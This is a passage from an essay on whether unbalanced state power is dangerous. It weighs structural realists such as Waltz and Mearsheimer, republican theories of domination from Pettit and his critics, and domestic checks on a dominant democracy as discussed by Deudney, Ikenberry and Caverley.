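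A small risk of a change for the worse adds up over time. Suppose that a benign government has a 2 percent chance each year of turning predatory. Its chance of staying benign through any one year is 98 percent, and to find its chance of staying benign for 35 years, which is about how long ago the Soviet Union collapsed, one multiplies 0.98 by itself 35 times. The chance that it turns predatory at some point is the remainder:

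1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.49 = 0.51

The odds are slightly worse than even. The 2 percent figure is an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. The calculation also assumes that every year carries the same risk, whatever happened in earlier years, so thirty quiet years would not change the risk in the thirty-first.

That assumption is probably wrong. Suppose instead that half of all benign-looking governments are perfectly safe and the other half have a 4 percent risk each year. The average risk in the first year is still 2 percent, but the chance of trouble within 35 years falls to about 38 percent. A long good record is then some evidence that a government is safe, since one that has behaved well for all 35 years is about four times as likely to be safe as risky. But dominance might gradually weaken a state's domestic checks. If the risk starts at 2 percent and rises by a tenth of a percentage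 point every year, the chance of trouble within 35 years is about 73 percent.

None of these figures depends on how strong the state is. If New Zealand had a 2 percent yearly chance of turning predatory, it would also be more likely than not to do so within 35 years, but the rest of the world could cope. Layne argues that judging a state by its intentions instead of its capabilities becomes more dangerous as power becomes more concentrated. In a world of several great powers, a state that has misjudged a rival's intentions can still organize a coalition or leave the problem to another state. These remedies may not be available against a single dominant power.

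But the state that acts as a counterweight can turn predatory too. If two great powers each have an independent 2 percent annual risk of doing so, the chance that at least one does within 35 years rises to about 76 percent. A balance of power therefore makes it more likely that some great power will turn predatory, but also more likely that it will be contained. Whether this is better overall depends on how well the balance works and how many wars it causes, and the calculation includes neither.

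### Whether dominance is safe for the state that has it

Mearsheimer starts from nearly the same premises as Waltz but gives the strongest state very different advice. Scholars call his version offensive realism and Waltz's version defensive realism. Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that because no state can be sure what others intend, the safest position is to be so strong that no other state could put up a serious fight. He thinks that oceans make it practically impossible to dominate the whole world, but that a great power should dominate its own region if it can.

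Waltz thought states should want enough power to be secure, and that those that seek much more usually provoke other states. In *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), Mearsheimer notes that Waltz expects states to seek power at their rivals' expense but never recommends starting a war to get it.

Waltz and Mearsheimer hardly disagree about the harm a dominant state can do to others. If Mearsheimer is right, weaker states have even more to fear, because a sensible dominant power has no reason to restrain itself. They disagree about whether dominance endangers the state that has it. Waltz thinks it does, and European history offers him support, since Napoleon and Hitler both ended in ruin. Mearsheimer can cite the United States, which has dominated the Western Hemisphere for more than a century without facing a serious coalition there. Waltz concedes the American case, writing that relatively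 weak and divided states may find it impossible to combine "despite ample provocation".

These cases may be compatible. The European conquerors faced several other strong states when they tried to dominate the continent, while the United States had no strong neighbour by the time it was a great power. Layne says that an established hegemon is harder to balance against than a rising one, and that structural realists failed to understand this in the 1990s. Defensive realism may therefore be good advice for a rising state but a poor guide to what happens if that state becomes a hegemon.

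A dominant state can still lose its advantage through its own actions. Layne recalls the Athenian politician Alcibiades, who argued that Athens had to keep extending its empire, because "if we cease to rule others, we are in danger of being ruled ourselves". The Athenians took his advice, invaded Sicily and lost their fleet and army.

### A prediction without a date

Waltz predicted that a new balance would form but said he could not tell from his theory when. He argued that the theory describes the pressures on states, and that other theories are needed to explain how quickly governments respond. In 2000 he wrote that the new balance was emerging slowly, although it would seem to historians to come "in the blink of an eye".

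Critics object that nobody could ever prove such a prediction wrong. Wohlforth, for example, argued that American superiority was great enough to last a long time. Waltz could agree that it might last for decades and still maintain that he would eventually be right.

Some of Waltz's more specific forecasts were wrong. He expected Germany or a west European state, Japan and China to be the next great powers, and thought that Japan's reluctance to build nuclear weapons would fade with the memory of the Second World War. Japan still has none, and neither Japan nor Germany has tried to offset American power. Layne admitted in 2006 that his and Waltz's predictions of a quick return to multipolarity had been wrong. He blamed internal problems in the likely challengers, and thought he and Waltz had overlooked how much other major powers might gain by siding with the United States. Waltz attributed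 the delay to the fact that the Cold War, unlike earlier great wars, did not leave several strong states that could easily form a new balance.

He was right about China. In 2000 he wrote that it would become a great power even without trying very hard, and that its economy could grow by 7 to 9 percent a year for another decade or more. It grew by about 10 percent a year over the next decade. But if China rose because its economy grew, helped by trade with the United States, its rise is doubtful evidence that states respond to unbalanced power by building up against it. Its rise would be better evidence if China had armed faster than its economic growth alone would explain.

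Waltz also thought that a dominant state could affect how soon others balanced against it. In his view, restraint could delay a new balance of power, though not forever. He contrasted Prussia's treatment of Austria with Germany's treatment of France. Prussia took no territory from Austria after defeating it in 1866, and Austria was an ally by 1879. Germany took Alsace and most of Lorraine from France in 1871 and earned its lasting enmity. He believed that the United States was repeating Germany's mistake by expanding NATO toward Russia. His view is much less discouraging for a benign state than the bare claim that others will fear it however well it behaves.

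### Intentions and ideas

Other critics say that Waltz leaves out what states think of each other. Alexander Wendt argued in "Anarchy Is What States Make of It" (1992) that states learn whether to be selfish or suspicious from how they treat one another, and that the lack of a world government does not by itself make them so. He later gave the example that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. Walt, who is himself a realist, similarly holds that states balance against threats, and that the threat a state poses depends on how near it is and how aggressive it seems, as well as on its power.

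This is plainly true of many friendships between unequal states. Canada has lived next to a far stronger country for more than a century and has not built an army to defend against it. But a Canadian army could not have stopped an American invasion anyway, so we cannot infer from the lack of balancing whether Canadians felt safe or merely saw no point. Feelings of safety can also change quickly. In January 2025, shortly before returning to the presidency, Donald Trump spoke of using economic force to join Canada to the United States, and would not rule out military force to take Greenland from Denmark, another ally.

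Wendt could reply that such threats alarm people because they break with a long friendship, and that intentions therefore matter. I think both sides can accept that intentions explain why a dominant state is or isn't feared today, but are a poor guarantee of how it will behave later, because they can change.

The historian Paul Schroeder also disputed Waltz's theory. He studied three hundred years of European history and found that states threatened by a stronger one often did not balance against it. Many tried to stay out of the way, which he called hiding, or joined the stronger side, which scholars call bandwagoning. Others tried to overcome the conflict by appealing to shared rules. During a crisis in the Holy Roman Empire in 1785, for example, some smaller German states could not stop Austria or Prussia by force, so they turned to law and tried to form their own union.

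Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman answered Schroeder in an exchange of letters, *History vs. Neo-realism* (1995). They argued that states which hide or join the stronger side are still looking after their own security, as realists expect, and that Waltz never said all states would balance. But they conceded that Schroeder's evidence was a problem for Waltz's theory. Schroeder replied by borrowing a physicist's phrase, "not even wrong", to describe realism, arguing that if every possible choice counts as realist behaviour, no historical evidence could count against it.

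Waltz replied in 2000 that counting cases misses the point, because balancing theory does not require most states to balance most of the time, only that major states have a strong tendency to do so "when they have to". Schroeder's complaint also applies to this reply, unless someone can specify in advance when major states have to balance.

Schroeder's evidence weakens Waltz's second conclusion much more than his first. A small state that joins the stronger side out of fear is no less afraid than one that resists. If weaker states often fail to combine against a dominant state, they have more reason to worry about their future, while the dominant state has less.

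## Whether depending on a well-meaning power is itself a harm

Structural realists worry about what an unchecked state might do later. Political philosophers called republicans (after the Roman republic, not the American party) go further and hold that people who depend on someone else's goodwill are already unfree, even if that goodwill lasts forever.

### The kindly master

The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him live where he likes and say what he thinks, and never punishes him. If freedom means non-interference, so that nobody obstructs your choices, this slave is more or less free. Philip Pettit, who helped revive republican theory, disagrees in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), arguing that the slave can do these things only because the master permits them. He says the Romans thought a slave entirely lacked freedom "no matter how much latitude their master chose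 to give them".

Pettit proposes that freedom is non-domination. Lovett and Pettit (2019) say in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that a person is free to do or not do something to the extent that nobody else has the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in that choice. Interference includes force, penalties, threats and deception.

Power must be "uncontrolled" to count as domination. Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and make her promise to return it only with a day's notice. If she refuses to give it to you tonight, she interferes with you but does not dominate you, because she is acting on your terms. The kindly master never interferes, but only his own character stops him. Lovett and Pettit do not count character as a control, because people need protection that would still work if the powerful person's wishes changed.

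They accept that no protection is complete. Their rough standard is the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without reason to fear or defer to each other's power to interfere. The test applies to important choices, such as where to live or what to say in public.

Burke imagined a Britain that could forbid any nation's trade but promised not to. On Pettit's view, foreign merchants would be trading by Britain's permission from the day it gained that power, even if it kept its promise.

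### From persons to states

The historian Quentin Skinner found that earlier republicans applied the same idea to whole countries. Enroth's *On the Uses of Republican Theory* quotes him as saying they thought a citizen could be free only in a free state, one that acts on the will of its own citizens and does not depend on anyone else's.

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) gives the example of a benevolent colonial government. Its laws may protect its subjects from one another so well that they can all look each other in the eye without fear or deference, which Pettit calls the eyeball test. But nothing forces the government to go on serving them, so they are in the same position as a slave with a kindly master.

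In "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010), Pettit extended the argument to relations between independent states. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, explains that Pettit cares about states for the sake of the individuals in them. If a foreign power can overrule a government that its citizens control, those citizens lose some of their influence over how they live. Pettit therefore thinks that representative states have a claim not to be under another state's power, but that oppressive ones do not. He calls it "madness" to treat the independence of an oppressive state as an ideal, since that could license mass murder.

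A benign hegemon could use this exception to claim that it dominates only the countries whose governments deserve it. Gädeke objects that people under a dictator still have the power to give themselves a new constitution, and that a foreign power that dominates their state also dominates them in that respect. She also argues that domination is a continuing relationship, so the freedom that a particular intervention brings cannot justify it. Her objection seems right about a standing power to overrule a country, but it is less persuasive against a single rescue after which the rescuer leaves.

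To dominate another state, a state must be able to interfere, more or less at will, in matters central to the other's self-government, and being stronger is not enough for that. In 1999 the United States was far stronger than Russia but could not have overthrown the Russian government without risking nuclear war, whereas it could have overthrown Panama's, as it had done ten years earlier.

Withholding help is harder to classify. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, remarks that a driver who passes a hitchhiker does not seem to interfere with the hitchhiker's choice. By the same reasoning, a strong state that never offered to protect a weak one has not interfered with it. But Pettit counts attaching a penalty to an option as interference, so a protector interferes if it threatens to leave unless its ally obeys. In the mid-1970s South Korea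 planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, but gave it up after American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance. The United States may well have been right to stop another country from getting nuclear weapons, but it used South Korea's dependence to do so.

### Consent and checks

South Korea signed its alliance with the United States voluntarily, but its consent doesn't settle whether the dependence is a harm. That depends on whether South Korea still controls the terms, as you do in the example of the drinks cabinet. A person who freely signs a contract of slavery is still a slave. A weak state with dangerous neighbours also has little choice about accepting a protector, and Pettit worries about contracts that exploit this kind of need.

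The right to leave an alliance helps a weaker state only against the power that the alliance itself creates. France could send American troops home, but a small neighbour of the United States could cancel every treaty with Washington and still be next to a country that could invade it.

According to Lovett and Pettit, some republicans think that the weaker party must itself control the stronger one, directly or indirectly. Others accept control by third parties who make common cause with the weaker party, or by well-designed legal constraints. Among states, control could come from the weaker state's own deterrent, reliable allies, or a court whose rulings the strongest state could not ignore. The International Court of Justice was not such a court in 1986, when it ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours.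 The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

According to *Free states for free citizens!?*, Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni think that states need international institutions to protect them from domination but must keep control of those institutions. Meeting both conditions is hard when one state is much stronger than the rest. An institution that can compel that state starts to resemble Dante's supreme judge, while one that the state controls offers the others little protection.

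It is hard to say whether the dominant state's own constitution makes foreigners less dependent on its goodwill. Pettit treats a state as a single agent that acts through its legislature, courts and officials, so to foreigners a congress that refuses to fund an invasion looks like the state restraining itself. But foreigners can sometimes use these institutions. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in American courts, against the wishes of the president and Congress. Those prisoners did not have to rely on goodwill alone, although only American judges could decide how much protection they had.

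### Whether a mere possibility can be a harm

Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks republicans worry too much about things that never happen. In a 2023 book that Pettit quotes, Kolodny says their complaint is that "there is some counterfactual world in which he doesn't treat you well".

Pettit replies by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. The possibility that somebody will one day gain power over you should concern you only as far as it is likely. But if somebody can already interfere with you whenever he wants, his power is a fact about the actual world, and it is a reason for concern in addition to the chance that he will use it.

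Suppose one dominant state has a 2 percent chance each year of turning predatory and another has a 0.02 percent chance. If only expected interference matters, the second state's neighbours have a hundredth as much to complain about. Pettit agrees that they should worry less than the first state's neighbours, but thinks both groups have the same complaint about being under another's power.

This shows that republicans are complaining about something real, but not that the power itself does harm. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, reports a counterexample from the philosopher Matthew Kramer. A gentle giant could overpower everyone nearby but prefers to live alone. Kramer says that the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free. Many people would agree but would feel differently about the slave's master, perhaps because the law and the rest of society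 support the master's claim to own the slave.

Republican theorists can answer that dependence changes how people behave even if nobody interferes. In the 1970s Finland was a democracy that had to stay on good terms with the Soviet Union. A Finnish publisher dropped Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago* rather than offend Moscow, and the Finnish translation came out in Sweden. This was a loss of freedom that a count of Soviet interventions would miss. But the Finns were careful because they thought Soviet retaliation was reasonably likely, so the example does not show that power matters regardless of how likely it is to be used.

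In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) describes unfreedom as exposure to the risk of arbitrary interference. This version of the argument is easier to defend, but a benign state can partly answer it by pointing to its record.

Kolodny has a different explanation of what is wrong with the kindly master. He thinks domination is an "unstable amalgam" of two concerns, safety from invasion and social hierarchy. The slave of a kindly master may be safe enough, but he is still the master's inferior. Pettit answers with Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If inferiority were the whole problem, he argues, a husband full of goodwill who regretted his legal power could solve it without any change in the law.

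Kolodny's view is harder to apply to states, because he thinks only human beings can be inferior to one another. On his view, Panama could not be inferior to the United States, though Panamanians might object to being ranked below American officials.

### Whether anyone could be free on these terms

Simpson argues that nobody could ever have republican freedom. He imagines three masters and a slave. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two can together. If one is eager to attack and the others refuse, the slave depends on the goodwill of those two. If all three are kind, Simpson says, the slave still depends on their goodwill, since they could change their minds and combine. Everyone in society is in a similar position, because some group of other people could always combine against them.

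Pettit cannot simply dismiss powers that people have only when they act together, because he relies on one himself. He thinks citizens control their government by being ready to resist it, in the last resort by revolution, which requires many people to act together. Simpson concludes that if the people have this power over the state, they also have it over any individual. Freedom must therefore depend partly on other people's virtue, which Pettit wanted to avoid.

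Lovett and Pettit reply that people who could form a gang are not yet a gang. Suppose a woman jogs in a park every evening and any two of her neighbours could overpower her. Two who wanted to could not do it together unless each knew what the other wanted and they had a plan. Sounding out a stranger about an assault is risky, so in a decent society most such gangs never form. Citizens who resist a coup can count on others to join them, but someone who proposes to persecute a random neighbour cannot. In his 2026 paper, Pettit adds that the rules of the road let drivers jointly avoid collisions but give them no plan for jointly attacking cyclists.

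This is a good reply for a large society with working laws. Moen (2023) is more cautious in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, finding that republican freedom may be possible but that its standard of protection is too vague to be sure.

The reply is much weaker for states. There are few great powers, they have permanent embassies in one another's capitals, and their generals routinely draw up war plans. Lovett and Pettit themselves say that three masters might find it very easy to team up. In 1772, Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to take large parts of Poland. A balance of power may keep each great power from dominating the others, but it can leave a smaller state at the mercy of all of them. The republican argument therefore supports a balance of power only if weaker states can use it too.

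### One strong protector or several violent neighbours

Some countries would clearly be worse off without a dominant ally. Estonia lost its independence to the Soviet Union in 1940 and has belonged to NATO since 2004. If the United States left the alliance, Estonians would depend less on Washington but have more to fear from Moscow.

A republican can agree that Estonia is freer with American protection. Lovett and Pettit want institutions that produce as much non-domination as can be expected, and one distant protector that rarely interferes may be better than a neighbour that has annexed the country before. Pettit similarly argues that people need a state, because without one the strong would dominate the weak, but that they then have to control it.

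Unbalanced power makes that second step harder because the weaker state has nobody else to turn to. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan dam, and Egypt got the money from the Soviet Union instead. The Soviet government was far less benign than the American one, but its rivalry with Washington gave Egypt some bargaining power. With only one possible lender, Egypt would have had to accept its terms or give up the dam.

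### What would answer the complaint

If Pettit is right that dependence is itself a harm, a dominant state cannot remove that harm by behaving well. Even if it is generous and keeps every promise, other countries still depend on its choosing to do so. The only remedy would be to give those countries the power to check it, which few strong states have wanted to do.

A dominant state can make others less dependent on it by giving them a check on its power that it can't easily take back. Germany did this with interest rates. For years before the euro, its central bank in effect set rates for much of western Europe, and it set them to suit Germany. When the euro began in 1999, that power passed to a council of seventeen people, on which the head of the German central bank had one vote. Germany could still leave the euro, but leaving would be very expensive for Germany. Giving other states weapons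 that stop working without the dominant state's spare parts doesn't make them much less dependent, because the dominant state can easily withhold the parts.

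## Whether a state's own institutions can replace outside checks

Few strong states have given up power as Germany did over interest rates. Defenders of a dominant democracy usually point instead to the checks it already has at home. Its government must win elections, ask a legislature for money and obey courts, and they argue that these requirements can provide much of the restraint that rival states would otherwise provide.

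### Between anarchy and hierarchy

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the American political scientist Daniel Deudney bases what he calls republican security theory on restraints of this kind. Its main claim is that people are secure only if they avoid both anarchy and hierarchy, in which nobody can stop the ruler. The English philosopher John Locke thought hierarchy could be much worse than anarchy. In a passage that Deudney cites in an earlier article, *The Philadelphian system* (1995), Locke wrote that he would rather face the arbitrary power of 100,000 single men than that of one man who commanded 100,000.

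According to Inoguchi's (2008) review of *Bounding Power*, Deudney begins by distinguishing restraints on violence that come from people's surroundings, such as a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons, from those that people have to build. New technology weakens the restraints that come from surroundings. Two towns a week's march apart can mostly ignore each other, but distance no longer protects countries that have nuclear missiles from one another. Deudney concludes that the area in which people need a common government grows as weapons improve, and now covers the whole world.

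A government that large would be terrifying if one group controlled it. Deudney therefore wants an arrangement he calls negarchy, in which the members can block one another but none can command the rest. Within a state, this means dividing power among separate institutions. Between states, it means each accepts limits on its freedom of action because the others do too.

His model is the United States between 1787 and 1861, and he takes much of his reasoning from the *Federalist Papers*. In the eighth essay, Hamilton predicted that if the American states split up, they would fear one another and keep standing armies, and frequent wars would strengthen their executives at the expense of their legislatures. To be safer, people would "at length become willing to run the risk of being less free". A union would remove that fear, but its government might become oppressive. In the fifty-first essay,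 James Madison answered that the people would divide power twice, first between the federal government and the states and then among the branches of each, and that the officials in each part would have a personal motive to resist the others.

Madison also counted on the state militias to check the federal government by force. In the forty-sixth essay he estimated that the federal government could support an army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, and that the states could oppose it with nearly half a million militiamen. Deudney accordingly describes the early union as neither a state nor a system of states, because it had no monopoly on legitimate violence but its members had much less autonomy than independent countries do.

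The United States no longer has this military check. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep black students out of a school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower put the Guard under federal command. He was enforcing a court order, so the lack of a military check worked in favour of liberty that time. Modern domestic checks depend on soldiers and officials obeying the law, because if they stopped, nobody inside the country could defeat the federal army.

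The early American union is also a doubtful model for a world with one dominant state, because none of its members was dominant. Virginia, the largest, had about a fifth of the population in 1790. The German Empire of 1871 is a closer comparison. Prussia had about three-fifths of the empire's people, its king was the emperor, and it had enough votes in the federal council to block any change to the constitution. The smaller German states had a say in the empire but could do little to restrain Prussia.

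The political system Deudney uses as his model ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers, so mutual vetoes do not always keep the peace, even among rough equals. Inoguchi asks how anyone could extend the model to the whole world without much violence or a new hierarchy, both of which the theory is meant to avoid.

### A voice for weaker allies

The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* describes the founding of the union and the post-1945 system linking the United States to the other industrial democracies as two creative moments in American history. John Ikenberry explains in *After Victory* (2001) why weaker countries might accept such a system instead of balancing against its leader.

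Ikenberry argues that a state that has just won a great war can dominate the others, abandon them, or use its temporary advantage to build an order that lasts. Because the weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, a far-sighted winner will practise what he calls strategic restraint. It ties itself to the others through institutions that make it harder for it to exploit its strength, and in return they cooperate willingly. The winner then doesn't have to coerce everyone, and it may keep a favourable order after its lead has shrunk.

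Ikenberry thinks a democracy can make this bargain more convincingly than a dictatorship. Foreign governments can follow its public debates and see a change of policy coming. They can also lobby its officials and legislators before it decides. A single leader can't easily reverse a commitment that many people had to agree to. He compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and finds by far the most extensive use of binding institutions after 1945.

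Allies could argue against American decisions, but they could rarely block them. In November 1950 President Truman told reporters that the use of the atomic bomb in Korea was under consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days. Truman promised to consult him before using the bomb but would not put the promise in writing. In 2003 France and Germany argued against the invasion of Iraq, but the United States invaded anyway.

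Turkey had more effect. Its parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and a division meant for the northern front had to go by sea to Kuwait instead. Turkey succeeded because it controlled territory the United States needed, and American openness had little to do with it. Ikenberry's theory explains fairly well why so few allies feel a need to balance against Washington, but the openness it describes helps them less once Washington has made up its mind.

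### Whom the domestic checks protect

Elections protect the people who can vote in them, and they work slowly. In November 2006 American voters, many of them angry about the war in Iraq, gave the Democrats both houses of Congress. Two months later President Bush announced that he was sending more than 20,000 additional troops there.

Legislatures can act faster, though presidents sometimes ignore them. The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. The lawyer Louis Henkin, whom Deudney quotes in *The Philadelphian system*, writes that its framers gave the president powers over foreign affairs only "slowly, reluctantly". But in April 1999 the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on whether to support the bombing of Yugoslavia, and the bombing continued. The British government, however, dropped its plan for military action in Syria in August 2013 after the House of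 Commons voted against it by 285 to 272.

Control of the budget is harder to evade. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so every new Congress has to decide whether to keep paying for it. Congress ended the American bombing of Cambodia in August 1973 by cutting off the money. This protected Cambodians as well as American taxpayers, but it came more than four years after the bombing started.

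Courts mainly protect people who can bring a case, and American judges usually refuse to decide whether a war is legal. Courts can also fail citizens. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld an order that excluded Japanese Americans, most of them citizens by birth, from the West Coast. The press can help foreigners who have no legal rights, but only if journalists find out about an abuse and readers care about it. When American news organizations published photographs of soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the public outcry added to the pressure to punish those responsible.

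### Foreigners do not vote

In all these cases, foreigners depend on the dominant state's own citizens to act for them. Burke knew from experience that this might protect them little. He led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, for abuses of British power in India. Indians had no vote in the Parliament that tried him. The trial opened in 1788, and the House of Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795.

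Defenders of domestic checks can reply that citizens and foreigners often want the same thing. Soldiers' families and the people those soldiers are fighting both want the war to end. In 1934 Congress set the Philippines on a path to independence, partly because American sugar and dairy producers wanted protection from Filipino competition. Filipinos benefited from American politics even though they couldn't vote in American elections. But they had to wait until independence suited enough Americans, more than thirty years after the United States had crushed their war of independence.

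### A brittle basis of peace

A more ambitious reply is the theory of the democratic peace, which holds that democracies rarely or never go to war with each other, though they fight many wars against other states. The political scientist Michael Doyle revived the idea in 1983, drawing on Kant, who had argued that citizens would hesitate to start wars whose burdens they would have to bear. Doyle's followers add that democracies respect governments like their own and can judge one another's intentions more easily. If the theory is right, a dominant democracy should be fairly safe for other democracies even without a rival to restrain it.

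Waltz accepts that democracies rarely fight one another but concludes that "the internal excellence of states is a brittle basis of peace". He questions how democracies are defined. Before 1914 some American scholars considered Germany a model democracy, with wide suffrage, honest elections and a legislature that controlled the budget. Germany's enemies revised this opinion once the war began. He also argues that democracies may have avoided war for reasons other than being democratic. Britain and France nearly fought over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, and Waltz doubts they could have risked war with Germany watching. A dominant state has no comparable third party to worry about, so peace between democracies under such pressure is poor evidence of how it would behave.

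He also points out that powerful states can often get what they want without a war, which matters a great deal when one state is dominant. His example is the Dominican Republic, where he writes that American troops toppled the elected president, Juan Bosch. In fact the Dominican army overthrew Bosch in 1963, and the American troops arrived in 1965, during a revolt to restore him. The correction does little to defend the democratic peace theory, since the United States still stopped an elected president's supporters from returning him to office. In Chile the United States worked against Allende largely in secret, which also kept American voters from judging the policy. Studies of the democratic peace usually count only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, a threshold neither episode meets.

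Still, Washington never treated Canada or Denmark the way it treated Chile. The political scientist John Owen suggests that peace between democracies depends on whether they see each other as liberal. Waltz answers that this "rather gives the game away", because a democracy at war is unlikely to think well of its enemy's constitution. Owen may well be right, but if so, a weaker democracy's safety depends on what people in the dominant state think of it. Countries that nobody regards as democratic have even less protection, and Waltz argues that democracies sometimes fight them to make them democratic.

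### Liberty that depends on safety

Domestic checks may also depend on conditions abroad. Evans (2009), in *The Republic and Its Problems*, describes an eighteenth-century worry that he calls the republican security dilemma. People thought a republic had to be small for its citizens to keep their public spirit, but a small republic could not defend itself. Standing armies made the problem worse. Montesquieu deplored an arms race in which kings borrowed and taxed to pay for their soldiers. The kings then used the soldiers and the loans to get money without a legislature's consent, and once they controlled both the money and the army, they no longer had to obey the law.

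According to Evans, many people thought Britain had escaped because it was an island. It could rely mainly on its navy, so the king had no excuse for a large army that might also dominate Parliament.

If danger from abroad destroys liberty at home, a state that no one can threaten should be the freest of all, which seems to favour unbalanced power. The United States before the Second World War fits this argument quite well. It had weak neighbours and two oceans, and in 1890 its army had fewer than 30,000 soldiers. Safety may also explain part of the democratic peace, since countries that face little danger find it easier to stay democratic and avoid war. Waltz cites a similar suggestion from the political scientist John Mueller that other conditions may cause both democracy and peace.

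But a dominant state may seek more than safety. Madison broke with Hamilton in the 1790s partly over this ambition. In Evans's account, Hamilton wanted a policy of American greatness, with a modern system of public credit and broad presidential powers in foreign affairs. Madison feared that this policy would let presidents make war on their own authority and would push the republic toward monarchy. Both could happen without any threat from a foreign army.

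The United States cut its active forces by about a third after the Cold War, but it still had nearly 1.4 million people in uniform in 2000. In September 2001, nineteen hijackers who belonged to no state's army killed almost 3,000 people. The Bush administration then secretly allowed the National Security Agency to intercept some of Americans' international communications without warrants. *The New York Times* revealed this in 2005, and in 2008 Congress changed the law to permit much of it under looser court supervision. The domestic checks had some effect, but unrivalled power had not removed the fear that Hamilton described.

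### Voters who do not pay

Kant's argument about citizens and war assumes that the people who decide on a war also have to fight it and pay for it. In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), the political scientist Jonathan Caverley asks what happens if they can shift those burdens to someone else. A democracy can spare its soldiers by fighting with expensive equipment, and it can tax the rich to pay for it. The average voter then gives up little when the country uses force, even if the country spends a lot.

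Suppose everyone pays the same share of their income in tax, and the household in the middle of the income distribution earns 70 percent of the average. A war that costs an average of $1,000 per household will cost this one $700. If each household values the result at $800, the middle household gains $100 while the country loses $200 per household. The majority will vote for the war. If the middle household earned even less relative to the average, it would accept wars with a larger net loss to the country. The calculation also leaves out costs to foreigners, which voters could ignore even if every household paid the same tax.

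Caverley finds an early example in the French war in Algeria. Between 1955 and 1957 France increased its troops there by two and a half times, but its spending rose nearly eightfold. It kept most conscripts away from the hardest fighting and exempted much of the middle class altogether. In September 1957, 51 percent of French respondents called the war the country's most important problem, but only 9 percent said it was the most important for themselves and their families.

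He tested the theory with opinion surveys, statistics on the behaviour of states, and three case studies. His reply to the reviewers in Lake, Coyne and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (2016) summarizes the results. Across 37 democracies, people with lower incomes were more likely to want higher military spending. In the United States and Israel, they were also more willing to use force. Democracies with heavily equipped armed forces were more likely to try to change the international status quo by military means, but he found no such pattern among other states. The case studies cover the United States in Vietnam, Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon, and Britain, whose empire grew rapidly after Parliament gave many poorer men the vote. He argues that leaders in the Vietnam and Lebanon wars relied on firepower because they expected voters to prefer it, although it was ill suited to fighting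 guerrillas.

By his figures, democracies took part in fewer than 15 percent of new military interventions from 1960 to 1989 and in 43 percent from 2000 to 2009. This increase is weaker evidence than it looks because the number of democracies also grew a great deal over that period. Their share would probably have risen even if each had behaved as before.

The reviewers had other doubts. David Lake noted that studies of other kinds of spending give little support to the economic model behind the theory, in which voters in the middle tax the rich for their own benefit. He also expected dictators to be even more aggressive, since they can make the poor pay and fight. Elizabeth Saunders argued that voters mostly follow politicians on foreign policy, so a poll that finds support for a war may only show that leaders have persuaded the public. Pascal Vennesson called the case studies selective,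 and Caverley readily agreed that he had chosen them to show what his theory could explain. He also accepted that voters seldom start wars themselves.

Saunders finds a weaker version of the theory more plausible, in which voters who don't feel the burden of a war let the government do as it likes. Even that version would weaken the case for domestic checks, because voters who barely notice a war have little reason to stop it. *Democratic Militarism* suggests that low casualties help to explain why such wars last so long. Javelin missiles were so expensive that British soldiers in Afghanistan called firing one "throwing a Porsche", but most British voters would never have noticed the expense.

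### Free at home, dominant abroad

Some critics of Deudney think he has too flattering a view of republics. During their decades-long war for independence from Spain, the Dutch seized colonies in Asia and entered the slave trade. England had abolished its monarchy when Oliver Cromwell sent the fleet that took Jamaica in 1655. These critics argue that such conquests were part of how republican liberty developed, since foreign land and trade helped pay for freedom at home.

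Deudney's own model, the American union before the Civil War, is one of their best examples. When the union broke up in 1861, it held almost four million people in slavery and had taken much of its territory from Native Americans. In a footnote to *The Philadelphian system*, he admits that many Native American peoples governed themselves quite democratically, and that American aggression against them counts against the theory of democratic peace.

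The Cherokee made full use of the domestic checks open to them. They lobbied Congress, but it passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, narrowly in the House. They then won a Supreme Court decision in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on their land, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 American soldiers drove out most of the Cherokee who remained, and thousands died. Before independence, the British government had tried to stop settlers from moving west of the Appalachians, but American self-government removed that outside restraint and gave the settlers votes.

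The balance inside the union made each section feel safer, but it could also encourage expansion. Southern politicians wanted new slave states, including Texas and Cuba, so that the free states would not outvote them in the Senate. *The Philadelphian system* quotes the historian David Potter on the paradox that Southerners who denied the union was a nation wanted to enlarge it, while Northern nationalists resisted most proposals for growth.

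This evidence shows that citizens can restrain their government for their own benefit and still let it do terrible things to outsiders. It doesn't prove that liberty at home depends on harming people abroad. Norway, for example, became a stable democracy without an overseas empire.

### Which dangers domestic checks reduce

Domestic checks are most useful against the loss of liberty inside the dominant state. The people they protect also operate them, and a court can reopen a closed newspaper or release a political prisoner more easily than any rival state could. The main risk is that officials stop obeying the courts, and the militia of half a million men that Madison relied on no longer exists to compel them.

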